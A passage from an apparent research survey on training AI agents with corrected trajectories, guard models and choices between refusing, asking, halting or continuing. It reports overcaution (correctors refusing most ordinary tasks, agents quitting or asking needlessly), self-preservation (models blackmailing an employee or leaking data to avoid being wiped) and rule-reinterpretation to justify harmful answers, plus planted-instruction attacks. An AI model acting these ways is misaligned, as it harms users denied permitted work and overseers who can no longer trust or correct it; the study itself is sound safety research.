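*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi et al., 2026) trains a similar corrector and restricts what it can read. The corrector gets the task, the tool names, the earlier thoughts and observations, and the current thought, but not the label marking whether the task is harmful, the reference solution or the explanation of the correction. This keeps it from relying on that information in use, but whoever writes the training targets needs the same limits. The critic needs them too, because a critic that has seen the outcome can reveal it to the rewriter through the critique.

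Another safeguard is to show a judge only $h_k$ and the new step, and ask it to find support in the context for each factual claim. A simple program can do part of this by flagging any name or number in the new thought that doesn't appear in $h_k$. MirrorGuard's data pipeline also requires a corrected thought to first have the agent inspect some evidence, such as a web address or a file's details, so that the agent looks up facts it couldn't have known instead of assuming them.

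Leakage is a particular risk when a model rewrites a whole run after it ends. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the teacher agent explores without an instruction, a model derives one from the agent's actions, and the teacher then rewrites its thoughts to match. A rewritten thought about the second page could easily use information that appeared only on the fifth.

### A trained agent and three correctors

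AutoSafe trains the agent itself, while Thought-Aligner and MirrorGuard each train a separate corrector and TRIAD trains a separate guard. If a developer removed the corrector or guard from one of these last three systems, the agent would go back to deleting the archive. Their results therefore show that a well-corrected thought can steer an agent, but not that an agent can learn from such corrections.

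| System | What training changes | Training data | Safety, before and after | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | The agent (Qwen2.5-7B here) | Risky scenarios from 500 instructions | Safe in 32% → 74% of ToolEmu scenarios | Tasks completed: 44% → 76% |
| Thought-Aligner | A separate 7B corrector | About 74,000 thoughts | GPT-4.1 agent safe in 43.1% → 95.2% of ToolEmu cases | Helpful in 24.3% → 18.8% |
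| MirrorGuard | A separate 7B corrector | 24,383 thoughts | UI-TARS agent unsafe in 66.5% → 13.0% of RiOSWorld cases | 5.1% false refusals on average |
| TRIAD | A separate 9B guard | 5,288 runs | Attacks succeed in 74.5% → 10.4% of cases | Tasks completed under attack: 28.5% → 68.6% |

The rows use different agents, tests and graders, so they don't rank the systems.

AutoSafe made all four open models that Zhou and colleagues trained much safer. On 32 cases from real systems, safety rose by 25 to 31 points. In an example much like the drive run, the untrained Llama model was asked to clean up old cache files and ran a forced delete on a list of folders that included `important_files`. The trained model listed the temporary folders first.

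The main doubt is that GPT-4o both decided which actions were safe enough to train on and graded the finished agent, so the agent may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments rather than to act safely. GPT-4o's agreement with human judges on safety was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.63 between humans). A fixed set of rules for detecting dangerous terminal commands gave the trained models even higher scores, 79% and 91%. This is reassuring for obvious dangers like mass deletion, but such rules would not detect that a folder belongs to another team.

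Thought-Aligner raised safety above 90% for all six agents on ToolEmu, but its effect on helpfulness was mixed. Some of the paper's finer comparisons are questionable. For example, two-stage training scored 97.2% for the DeepSeek-V3 agent, against 85.4% for single-stage training, but the same two-stage setup scored 92.2% in the main results.

Thought-Aligner also transfers poorly to other settings. In MirrorGuard's tests, where it read written descriptions of the screen, it wrongly refused 62.4% of ordinary computer tasks. The two papers share four authors, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the result. In a further test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of tasks that looked risky but were authorized. Thought-Aligner raised this to 32.6%. Yang and colleagues' own corrector, whose training data also includes mistaken refusals turned back into useful work, raised it to 57.8%.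 Neither corrector reduced GPT-5.5's near-perfect record on tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, but across all types of task, Yang and colleagues' corrector lowered its safety from 99.4% to 95.5%.

MirrorGuard is trained only on text and then works from screenshots. About 61% of its training thoughts need correction, and the rest are safe thoughts from harmless tasks, included so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Its false refusal rate is low, at 5.1%, but that is two refusals in only 39 tasks. The rate is also weak evidence about task completion, since Zhang and colleagues counted refusals instead because the agents completed so few of these tasks even without a defense.

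*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, which was built because most guards can only allow or block. Before each tool call, TRIAD's guard model, Tri-Guard, writes a short analysis and gives a verdict of "proceed", "update" or "refuse". If the verdict is "update", the analysis goes into the agent's context, the agent revises its plan, and Tri-Guard checks the revision, up to three times. Once an action passes, the analysis is dropped and only the final plan, the action and the tool output enter the history, much as the training procedure deletes its critique. Of the plans that Tri-Guard sent back, 93.4% needed just one more revision.

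The "update" option explains most of TRIAD's usefulness. With an untrained version of the same guard model, about 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed only about 26% of the original tasks because the guard refused so often. Training raised attack success to 10.4% and task completion to 68.6%. The training data, generated with GPT-5.4, labels harmless runs "proceed", runs hijacked by planted instructions "update", and openly harmful requests "refuse". A careless deletion on an ordinary request, as in the drive run, fits none of these labels well.

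## Must a correction give reasons as well as the right action?

The corrected drive run contains a new action, clearing `cache`, and a new thought that explains it. The action alone saves the design team's archive, so a developer could leave out the thought. The main evidence against leaving it out comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that compared several ways of training a model to turn down an unethical option.

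Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent harms people to protect itself or its goal. In one fictional test, a model reads company email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. The researchers used three such "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

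They first trained the model on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, the model acted in them, and a judge model kept the transcripts in which it left the bait alone. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%, although all of them showed the right choice. Selecting transcripts with the model that scores responses in Anthropic's ordinary training worked less well.

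### Sampling with a prompt, then deleting it

Kutasov and colleagues next added a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives, before sampling new transcripts. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

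Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, use the same technique to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and their loss shows how it works. For a prompt $x$ and an added instruction $I$, it is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\varphi(x, y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid I, x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\varphi$ is 1 if a safety filter accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The instruction appears on the right, where the response is sampled, and is missing on the left, where the model trains. The model therefore learns to do unprompted what it previously did only when prompted. Deleting the critique from a rewritten run serves the same purpose.

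This also helps to explain why filtering alone did so little. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that a response sampled without the instruction passes the filter. At the start of training, the average push from the accepted responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid \varphi = 1\right] = \nabla_\theta \log \alpha(x)$$

This is close to zero when $\alpha(x)$ is close to 1, because the accepted responses are then almost exactly what the model would have written anyway. The model could learn more from scenarios it usually gets wrong, but few of its responses to them pass the filter. Lee and colleagues tested an extreme case, a baseline that kept a prompt only if five sampled responses all passed. A prompt that the model handles safely 90% of the time is kept with probability $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, compared with 0.03% for one that it handles safely 20% of the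 time. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and an over-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the filtered data, and 4.5% with the added instruction.

The published excerpts from Kutasov and colleagues' data show what the added paragraph changed. Without it, an agent that assesses damaged ships reads staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. Its response is mostly about ship safety, repair times and the rival's record, and then it rules out sabotage in a sentence about its integrity. With the paragraph, an agent that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, calls the metric unfair and plans to object through proper channels.

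In the drive run, the first kind of response might be, "`cache` holds 45 GB, which covers the request. I'll clear it." The second might be, "`render-archive` is larger, but it belongs to the design team, and I can't tell whether they have a copy. Making room for marketing doesn't justify deleting their work without asking. I'll clear `cache`, which is enough." Both lead to the same command. The ship agent did give one moral reason, though, so the experiment compared a little deliberation about values with a lot of it.

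### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from ordinary conversations without any agent actions. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. They built it in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for the model, into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
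3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the draft, for example by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. Sample a response with an added system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much capacity automated defenses should be able to cut without human approval. The response does not give a number. It raises the question of why an earlier automated reaction cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software take easily reversed measures on its own while people approve drastic ones.

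Training on three million tokens of this data reduced misalignment to about 1%. Leaving out step 4 gave 2%, which is within the margin of error, but leaving out step 6 gave 19%, barely better than no training. Reasons alone do not easily explain this result, because the responses from step 5 came from a model that had just received instructions about values. Such instructions were enough in the honeypot scenarios but had almost no effect here. The rewrite may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have improved the advice itself. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 for this work and expect newer models to be able to combine the last two steps.

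Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that so little chat data matched 85 million tokens of agent scenarios because the conversations teach ethical reasoning, which applies no matter who has to act. The trained model's behavior in the blackmail test fits this. The model lists five options much as an adviser would, rejects blackmail as manipulation, and accepts the wipe as a legitimate company decision.

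The training may also have strengthened the model's sense of its own role. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that it was continuing a dramatic story about an AI instead of deciding as Claude would. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chat without tools, so it may have learned little about how Claude should act in such scenarios. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

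The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens does not cleanly test either explanation, because the advice responses went through a final rewrite and the honeypot responses apparently did not. The accounts differ on this point. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, attributes the 3% result to rewritten responses, while the detailed version attributes it to responses sampled with an added prompt.

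### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the test score without improving results on Anthropic's broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The experimental model trained on difficult advice had the best overall misalignment score on an older version of the audit, ahead of models trained on the small and large honeypot sets. Anthropic has since found further concerning behavior by testing models in a wider range of simulated deployments.

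This warning applies especially to edited trajectories, because a corrected run is about as close to the original failure as training data can be. An agent trained on the corrected drive run should at least be tested on something other than shared drives.

### What else changed along with the reasons

In these datasets, "reasons" means an explanation the user can read. Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning some models write before they answer, so their results do not directly show whether a correction needs private reasoning.

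To test private reasoning, Lee and colleagues removed it from their refusals but kept it in their ordinary answers. Their combined measure of harm and over-refusal rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8B one. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model, which could explain the losses even if safety reasons have no special value. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, safety also fell substantially without the reward for safety reasoning.

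Several things besides the reasoning changed at once in Anthropic's data. A prompt about values can also make responses longer, better written and more cautious. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference, but their length or quality might. A stricter test would keep the action fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

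The honeypot set consisted of runs that were already safe, and the advice came from the constitution, so most of this data did not begin with an unsafe run. A developer could adapt the method by returning to the context just before the bad step, sampling again with an added prompt, and then deleting that prompt, but Kutasov and colleagues did not compare this with other ways of correcting a failure.

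### Tests outside Anthropic's models

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came close to the stricter test with a deliberately trivial behavior. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box, and checked whether it also boxed answers to questions about things like gifts and food. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the examples alone. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%.

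The effect survived when they masked the boxed answer out of the loss (97.4%). This makes sense if the explanation comes first, because the probability of a thought $t'$ followed by an action $a'$ in context $h$ splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(t', a' \mid h) = \log \pi_\theta(t' \mid h) + \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h, t')$$

Once training has made the thought likely, the action can follow even with little direct training on the action itself. But a neutral sentence saying only that the question was one of a larger set still produced 62.5% boxing, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. The sentence that worked best also states a policy without justifying it, so the results are better evidence for telling a model the general rule than for explaining why the rule is good.

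Their second experiment did vary the justification. When asked whether to kill a harmless spider, the assistant in both versions of the training data recommends moving it outdoors, in one because the spider may be able to suffer and in the other because this avoids a mess. Models trained on the first kind of answer showed more concern for animals in new conversations. However, the judge scored expressed concern, which the second version had removed, so the result is little evidence of whether the models would act differently.

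Training a model on reasons written by another model can also lower its performance on other tasks. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% on a set of hard science questions before training. It scored 67–69% after training on explanations it had rewritten itself, and 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had rewritten them. But Qwen's own explanations instilled the target behavior less strongly.

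Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, better control for writing quality. They adapted the difficult-advice method, added fictional stories, and trained small add-on modules for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used a nearly identical pipeline to produce a control set of about the same size from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. The control data made their main test model easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests, while the constitution data made it harder, so good writing alone doesn't explain the benefit. The constitution-trained modules also nearly eliminated cases in which an agent leaked embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid shutdown.

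Lowet and Kurzeja sampled the final responses from Claude Opus 5 with the relevant part of the constitution in the prompt and did not rewrite them, which suggests that step 6 is unnecessary when the model writing the responses is strong enough. However, the strongest modules raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. The control set lacked both ethical choices and ethical explanations, so the experiment supports training on values but does not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of showing the right action.

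Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained separate copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the rules from a value. The three models behaved similarly, both after this training and after further training that rewarded them for breaking the rules.

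This is a fair warning against assuming that any reason will help, though the value was odd. The model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That argument is much weaker than the case-by-case advice in Kutasov and colleagues' data. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. They note that in an earlier experiment, explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse to break them.

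After training that rewarded answers to harmful requests, their constitution-trained models often reinterpreted the rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. A model with the same rewards but no constitution training did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Learning to discuss rules evidently doesn't stop a model from arguing that they don't apply when training rewards it for doing so.

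Written reasons may not be necessary for broad improvement either. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found gains well beyond the training domains. Reinforcement learning scores what a model produces, so nobody has to write an explanation for the model to copy.

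### When the reason is only a rule

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested, without training the model, whether deliberation changes what it does. In one scenario, a hospital administrator must report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that saves three jobs. As an observer, the small open model OLMo-3-7B judged that reporting the honest figure was right. When it was placed in the administrator's role and told to answer with a single letter, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

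Models were less likely to make the wrong choice when they reasoned about the stakes before choosing than when they restated the situation under the same length limit. The probability was 7.7 percentage points lower in OLMo-3 and 35 points lower in Llama-3.1-8B, so length alone can't explain the effect. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

But deliberation made the models more likely to follow whatever rule was written down. Reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward following an approval rule even when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. A correction to the drive run could encourage the same habit if its only reason were "The note says to ask first." An agent that learns to obey notes might also obey one planted by an attacker, such as "Email these files to this address before cleaning up." If the correction's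 reason is instead that the archive is another team's work and may be irreplaceable, it gives the agent no reason to send the files anywhere.

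## Should the correction stop, ask, refuse or carry on safely?

A correction can save the design team's archive in four ways. The agent can *halt* and report where things stand. It can *ask* for permission or a missing fact and wait for the answer. It can *refuse* the request and explain why. Or it can *continue* by a safer route and finish the job. All four would pass a check that the archive still exists, but they teach different habits. An agent trained only on refusals may stop cleaning up drives, and one trained only on questions may ask before emptying a trash folder.

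Halting and refusing both end the run. An agent refuses because it objects to the request itself, but it halts because of the circumstances, so a request that it halts on now might be fine an hour later. Stopping after harm has begun is a separate problem, covered later.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on the user's goal, who has authorized what, how hard the action is to undo, and whether a safe route exists. Using only what the context shows at the bad step, an editor can work through these in order:

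1. If the user's goal is harmful, refuse and give the reason.
2. If some route reaches the goal using only authorized actions that are easy to undo or are plainly what the user asked for, take it. The agent can read more files to look for such a route.
3. If every remaining route needs an action that is hard to undo or may lack permission, ask someone with the authority to approve it.
4. If nobody can answer, halt, leave everything in place and report what remains.

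The drive example gives a different answer for each set of facts:

| What the agent knows at step 3 | Correction | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| `cache` holds 45 GB of temporary files | Clear `cache` | A safe route meets the goal |
| `cache` holds only 10 GB, and the archive belongs to design | Clear `cache`, then ask design about the archive | Only design can approve the deletion |
| `cache` is empty, and the archive belongs to the user's own team, with no sign of a backup | Ask the user | The user has authority but may not want to lose it |
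| `cache` is empty, the archive belongs to design, and the job runs overnight with nobody to ask | Halt and report the shortfall | No answer is available |
| The user wants design's archive gone so that design misses a deadline | Refuse | The goal is harmful |
| `cache` is empty, and the company's approval system shows that design agreed to the deletion | Delete the archive | Permission exists, so refusing would be over-refusal |

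Published schemes make similar distinctions. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a guard model to sort each proposed action into "execute", "ask" or "refuse". "Ask" covers acceptable actions whose intent or target is unclear, and "refuse" covers actions that are unacceptable whatever the user intended.

The right answer can also depend on the user. Chen and colleagues paired some of their 9,203 recorded steps with short user profiles. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one has already approved routine work. On pairs of cases where adding the profile changed the right answer, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 72.5% of the time without the profile and 56.5% with it. The trained guard scored 88.4% without it and 87.0% with it. Edited runs need to state the user's preferences and permissions in the context, because otherwise two correct edits of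 the same step could teach the model opposite responses.

### What refusals and safe continuations each teach

SCOPE, which Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Task Completion*, offers the most direct comparison of refusing with continuing. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that operates a computer from screenshots, on three kinds of runs:

- 2,199 *capability* runs, which complete an ordinary task
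- 460 *safe continuations*, which avoid a hazard and still complete the task
- 81 refusals of harmful requests or of tasks with no safe route

None of these is a rewritten failure. To get the safe continuations, Kang and colleagues took ordinary tasks that already had an automatic check and injected a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up, a fake login page or malicious instructions in a note. The user's goal and the check stayed the same. They scored each run as

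$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[(s_t, a_t) \notin \mathcal{H}]$$

where $r_c$ is the score for completing the task and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden events. One forbidden event at any step makes the product zero, even if the agent cleans up afterward. Giving up doesn't earn full credit either, because it lowers $r_c$.

Kang and colleagues then varied the mixture but kept the number of training steps the same. OSWorld measures ordinary computer skills. OS-BLIND has 300 tasks in which an instruction looks harmless but leads to harm in its context.

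| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Capability runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Capability runs and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Capability runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Capability runs and additional refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The 81 refusals made up only 3% of the data, but removing them lowered attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Replacing the safe continuations with more refusals left avoidance almost unchanged but lowered OSWorld success from 49.7% to 43.2%, a loss of about 23 of its 361 tasks. Leaving the continuations out without replacing them lowered success by only 1.2 points, which could easily be noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra refusals reduce task success than that safe continuations are essential.

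Attack avoidance is also a crude measure. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent gets the same score whether it works around the hazard, refuses the task or fails for an unrelated reason. The measure therefore favors refusals and gives no extra credit for the skill that safe continuations teach. A fairer test on OS-BLIND would also check whether the agent finished the user's task.

### Making refusal an action

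The timing of a refusal matters as much as the decision to refuse. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan et al., 2026) presents MOSAIC, which gives an agent an explicit safety check and a refusal tool. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can then reason in a separate block about harm, permissions and irreversible effects. After that, it can go ahead, revise the plan, ask the user, or end the run by calling the refusal tool with a justification.

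MOSAIC does not use rewritten runs. The model attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts. The main part of a run's reward is

$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

where $P$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_i$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A run that refuses before touching anything can therefore beat one that follows a planted instruction and backs out later, although both end in a refusal. When Agarwal and colleagues gave each run a separate score instead, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, compared with 87% under pairwise comparison.

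The effect of training depended on how the model behaved beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing 74% of harmful tasks to 87%, while its refusals of harmless ones barely changed (13% to 15%). Phi-4 initially refused far too often. Training cut its refusals of harmless tasks from 43% to 19%, but its refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 94% to 88%, and the success rate of attacks planted in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%. Qwen3-4B went from refusing 13% of harmless tasks to 23%.

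The explicit check seems to help some models. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, even though it still had the refusal tool. But the trained Qwen3-4B used the check on just 0.1% of its turns, so the check can hardly explain that model's results.

Even without training, giving a model these options can make it refuse harmless tasks. With the check and the refusal tool, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 0% to 92% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 19% on harmless ones.

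### Harmless runs keep refusals in bounds

Training on harmless uses of the same tools can stop refusals from spreading to legitimate requests. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started with 240 abstract sequences of actions that could serve a harmful purpose. A language model turned these into harmful requests and also into legitimate ones, including borderline cases such as security testing. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral-Large carried out the legitimate requests in a simulated environment. The final set had 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from other tool-use datasets.

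Training on it had these effects on AgentHarm:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Removing the legitimate runs from the training data lowered Qwen's score on harmless tasks from 64.2% to about 35%. With an added prompt to refuse harmful requests, the trained Qwen model refused 97.2% of harmful tasks, but also 29.0% of harmless ones.

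AgentAlign trains the model only to choose between doing a task and refusing it. The drive request doesn't fit this choice well, because it is legitimate but carrying it out involves a hazard. AgentAlign also leaves out interaction with users during a run, so the model isn't trained to ask them questions.

### The cost of refusing too much

Older tests of over-refusal look at how a chatbot replies to harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues point out that these tests don't measure whether an agent carries out authorized work with its tools. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests this in conversations that average 14.7 turns. It classifies each run as safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or, if a technical failure leaves the outcome unclear, indeterminate. A refusal counts as an over-refusal if the policy in force at that moment permitted the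 action, and as correct otherwise. An approval that was valid earlier in the run may have expired.

Among 13 models, over-refusal ranged from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. These two models also had the lowest and highest rates of unsafe completion, at 2% and 58%. A model with poor judgment can therefore make both mistakes often, and more refusal doesn't necessarily mean more safety. But caution can still reduce the number of permitted tasks a model completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of runs unsafely, but when Asif and colleagues gave it permitted "safe twins" of the adversarial tasks, it completed 74% of them. Llama-3.3-70B had a somewhat higher unsafe rate, 7%, and completed 98% of the twins.

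Twins would be useful in training data too. For every run in which the agent leaves the archive alone, a developer could add one in which the design team has approved the deletion and the agent deletes it. The model then has to learn to check for permission, because the word "archive" no longer predicts the answer.

BLINDSPOT also recorded agents that refused at first but gave in when the user kept pressing. A training trajectory that ends at the refusal contains no example of how to respond to continued pressure, so some trajectories should include a second request.

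### Stopping when in doubt

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would stop if told they could. They ran 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 cases with three prompts and no training. The first was an ordinary agent prompt, the second mentioned that the agent could quit, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. The third prompt also told the agent not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or if it could safely gather the information first.

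Mentioning the option to quit raised average safety by 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 3. The explicit rules raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect of the rules varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit 12% of tasks, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe.

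The loss of helpfulness is probably larger than 0.03 suggests. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. ToolEmu's tasks are also designed to contain risks, so they provide little evidence of how often these agents would abandon ordinary work. The standard helpfulness grading, which includes the safety wording that Plaut removed, may also reward an agent for stopping.

To produce training data, a developer could sample with these rules in the prompt and then delete the rules, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their added paragraph. But some of the resulting "quits" would be questions. In one of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples, a user wants to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent stops and asks which one to use, and the run ends before it can make the transfer.

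### Answering an inserted question

If a corrected run is to continue past a question, something has to play the user. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, have the environment answer "yes" or "no" at random. Their policy is to execute harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and verify sensitive ones with the user. For a sensitive request, the reward is

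$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[C \wedge \big((y = 1 \wedge A) \vee (y = 0 \wedge \neg A)\big)\big]$$

where $C$ means that the agent asked, $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $A$ means that it performed the action. The agent earns the reward only if it asks and then does what the answer says.

The random answer matters because an agent could otherwise earn nearly full reward while ignoring it. Suppose the simulated user says yes with probability $p$ and the format is always correct. An agent that follows the answer earns 1 on average, one that asks and then always acts earns $p$, and one that asks and then always stops earns $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.95, the agent that always acts loses only 0.05, so it has little incentive to use the answer. If $p$ is 0.5, always acting and always stopping each lose half the reward.

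In an edited run, the simulated user should answer the question the agent asked, using only what that person would know, rather than reply by coin flip. If a vague "Shall I continue?" always gets the reply "Yes, but don't touch the archive", the agent learns to rely on warnings that a real user may not give. A "yes" also doesn't make an action safe if the user has no authority to approve it. The marketing user, for example, can't approve deleting the design team's archive, and training the agent to act on that user's "yes" would teach it that anyone's approval is enough.

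If the person answers "no", the edited run should also show the agent either looking for a route that the answer allows or stopping. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described an agent that tried another approach after several denials, which left the person unsure whether it still respected the boundary.

This kind of training can have a strong effect. On Sha and colleagues' own test of sensitive requests, a 7B model trained against both malicious users and malicious tools went from 0% to 97.3%, and a 14B model from 0% to 86.2%. But on BFCL-Live, a test of ordinary tool use, the 7B model fell from 75.2% to 54.7% and the 14B model from 74.8% to 42.2%. These results don't support their description of the loss of general ability as small.

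One of their examples also shows how easily an agent can learn to ask for approval too often. A system administrator tells the agent to remove the temporary files in a folder called `old_cache`, and the trained agent asks for approval because deletion is irreversible, even though the administrator has just named the folder and requested the deletion. Stock confirmations and refusal templates, which come up again later with EffectWorld, are easy to insert but don't take into account whether the user has already authorized the action.

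### The cost of asking too often

Unnecessary questions can make an agent less safe, because people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An added question should therefore state the effect, such as "This permanently deletes 60 GB of the design team's work."

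*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates the problem by assuming that each prompt in a session makes the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the agent never asked for confirmation, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The small gap between the last two depends on the assumed fatigue, so it is weak evidence for any particular policy. Confirmation also did not stop split payments like the earlier $9,000 invoice, which always succeeded unless there was a limit on the total, which blocked them all.

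Fatigue affects training data as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadline pressure instead of a real preference. A developer who treats every logged "allow" as proof that an action was acceptable could train the agent on approvals that users gave without really considering the action.

A better way to reduce questions is to make more actions safe to take without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act freely inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

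Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of mistake. The *over-ask rate* is the share of actions the agent should execute but asks about, and the *under-ask rate* is the share it should ask about but executes. DeepSeek-V3 had an over-ask rate of 3.7% and an under-ask rate of 57.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 was more balanced, at 13.5% and 14.8%, and the trained guard's rates were both about 5%. Some of the guard's advantage probably comes from having learned the labeling rules. On an email service that wasn't in its training data, its over-ask rate rose to 16.5%, and its lead in accuracy over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 points to 4.5.

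The guard also has an adjustable threshold $\tau$. Unless "refuse" is the most likely verdict, it lets the action through when

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \geq \tau$$

where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are its probabilities for "execute" and "ask". The setting that best balanced the two errors was 0.38 for a ticketing service and 0.78 for a password manager. An agent trained on edited runs has no such dial, so its developer has to control how often it asks through the mix of questions and safe continuations in the data.

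## Can an agent learn to recover once harm has begun?

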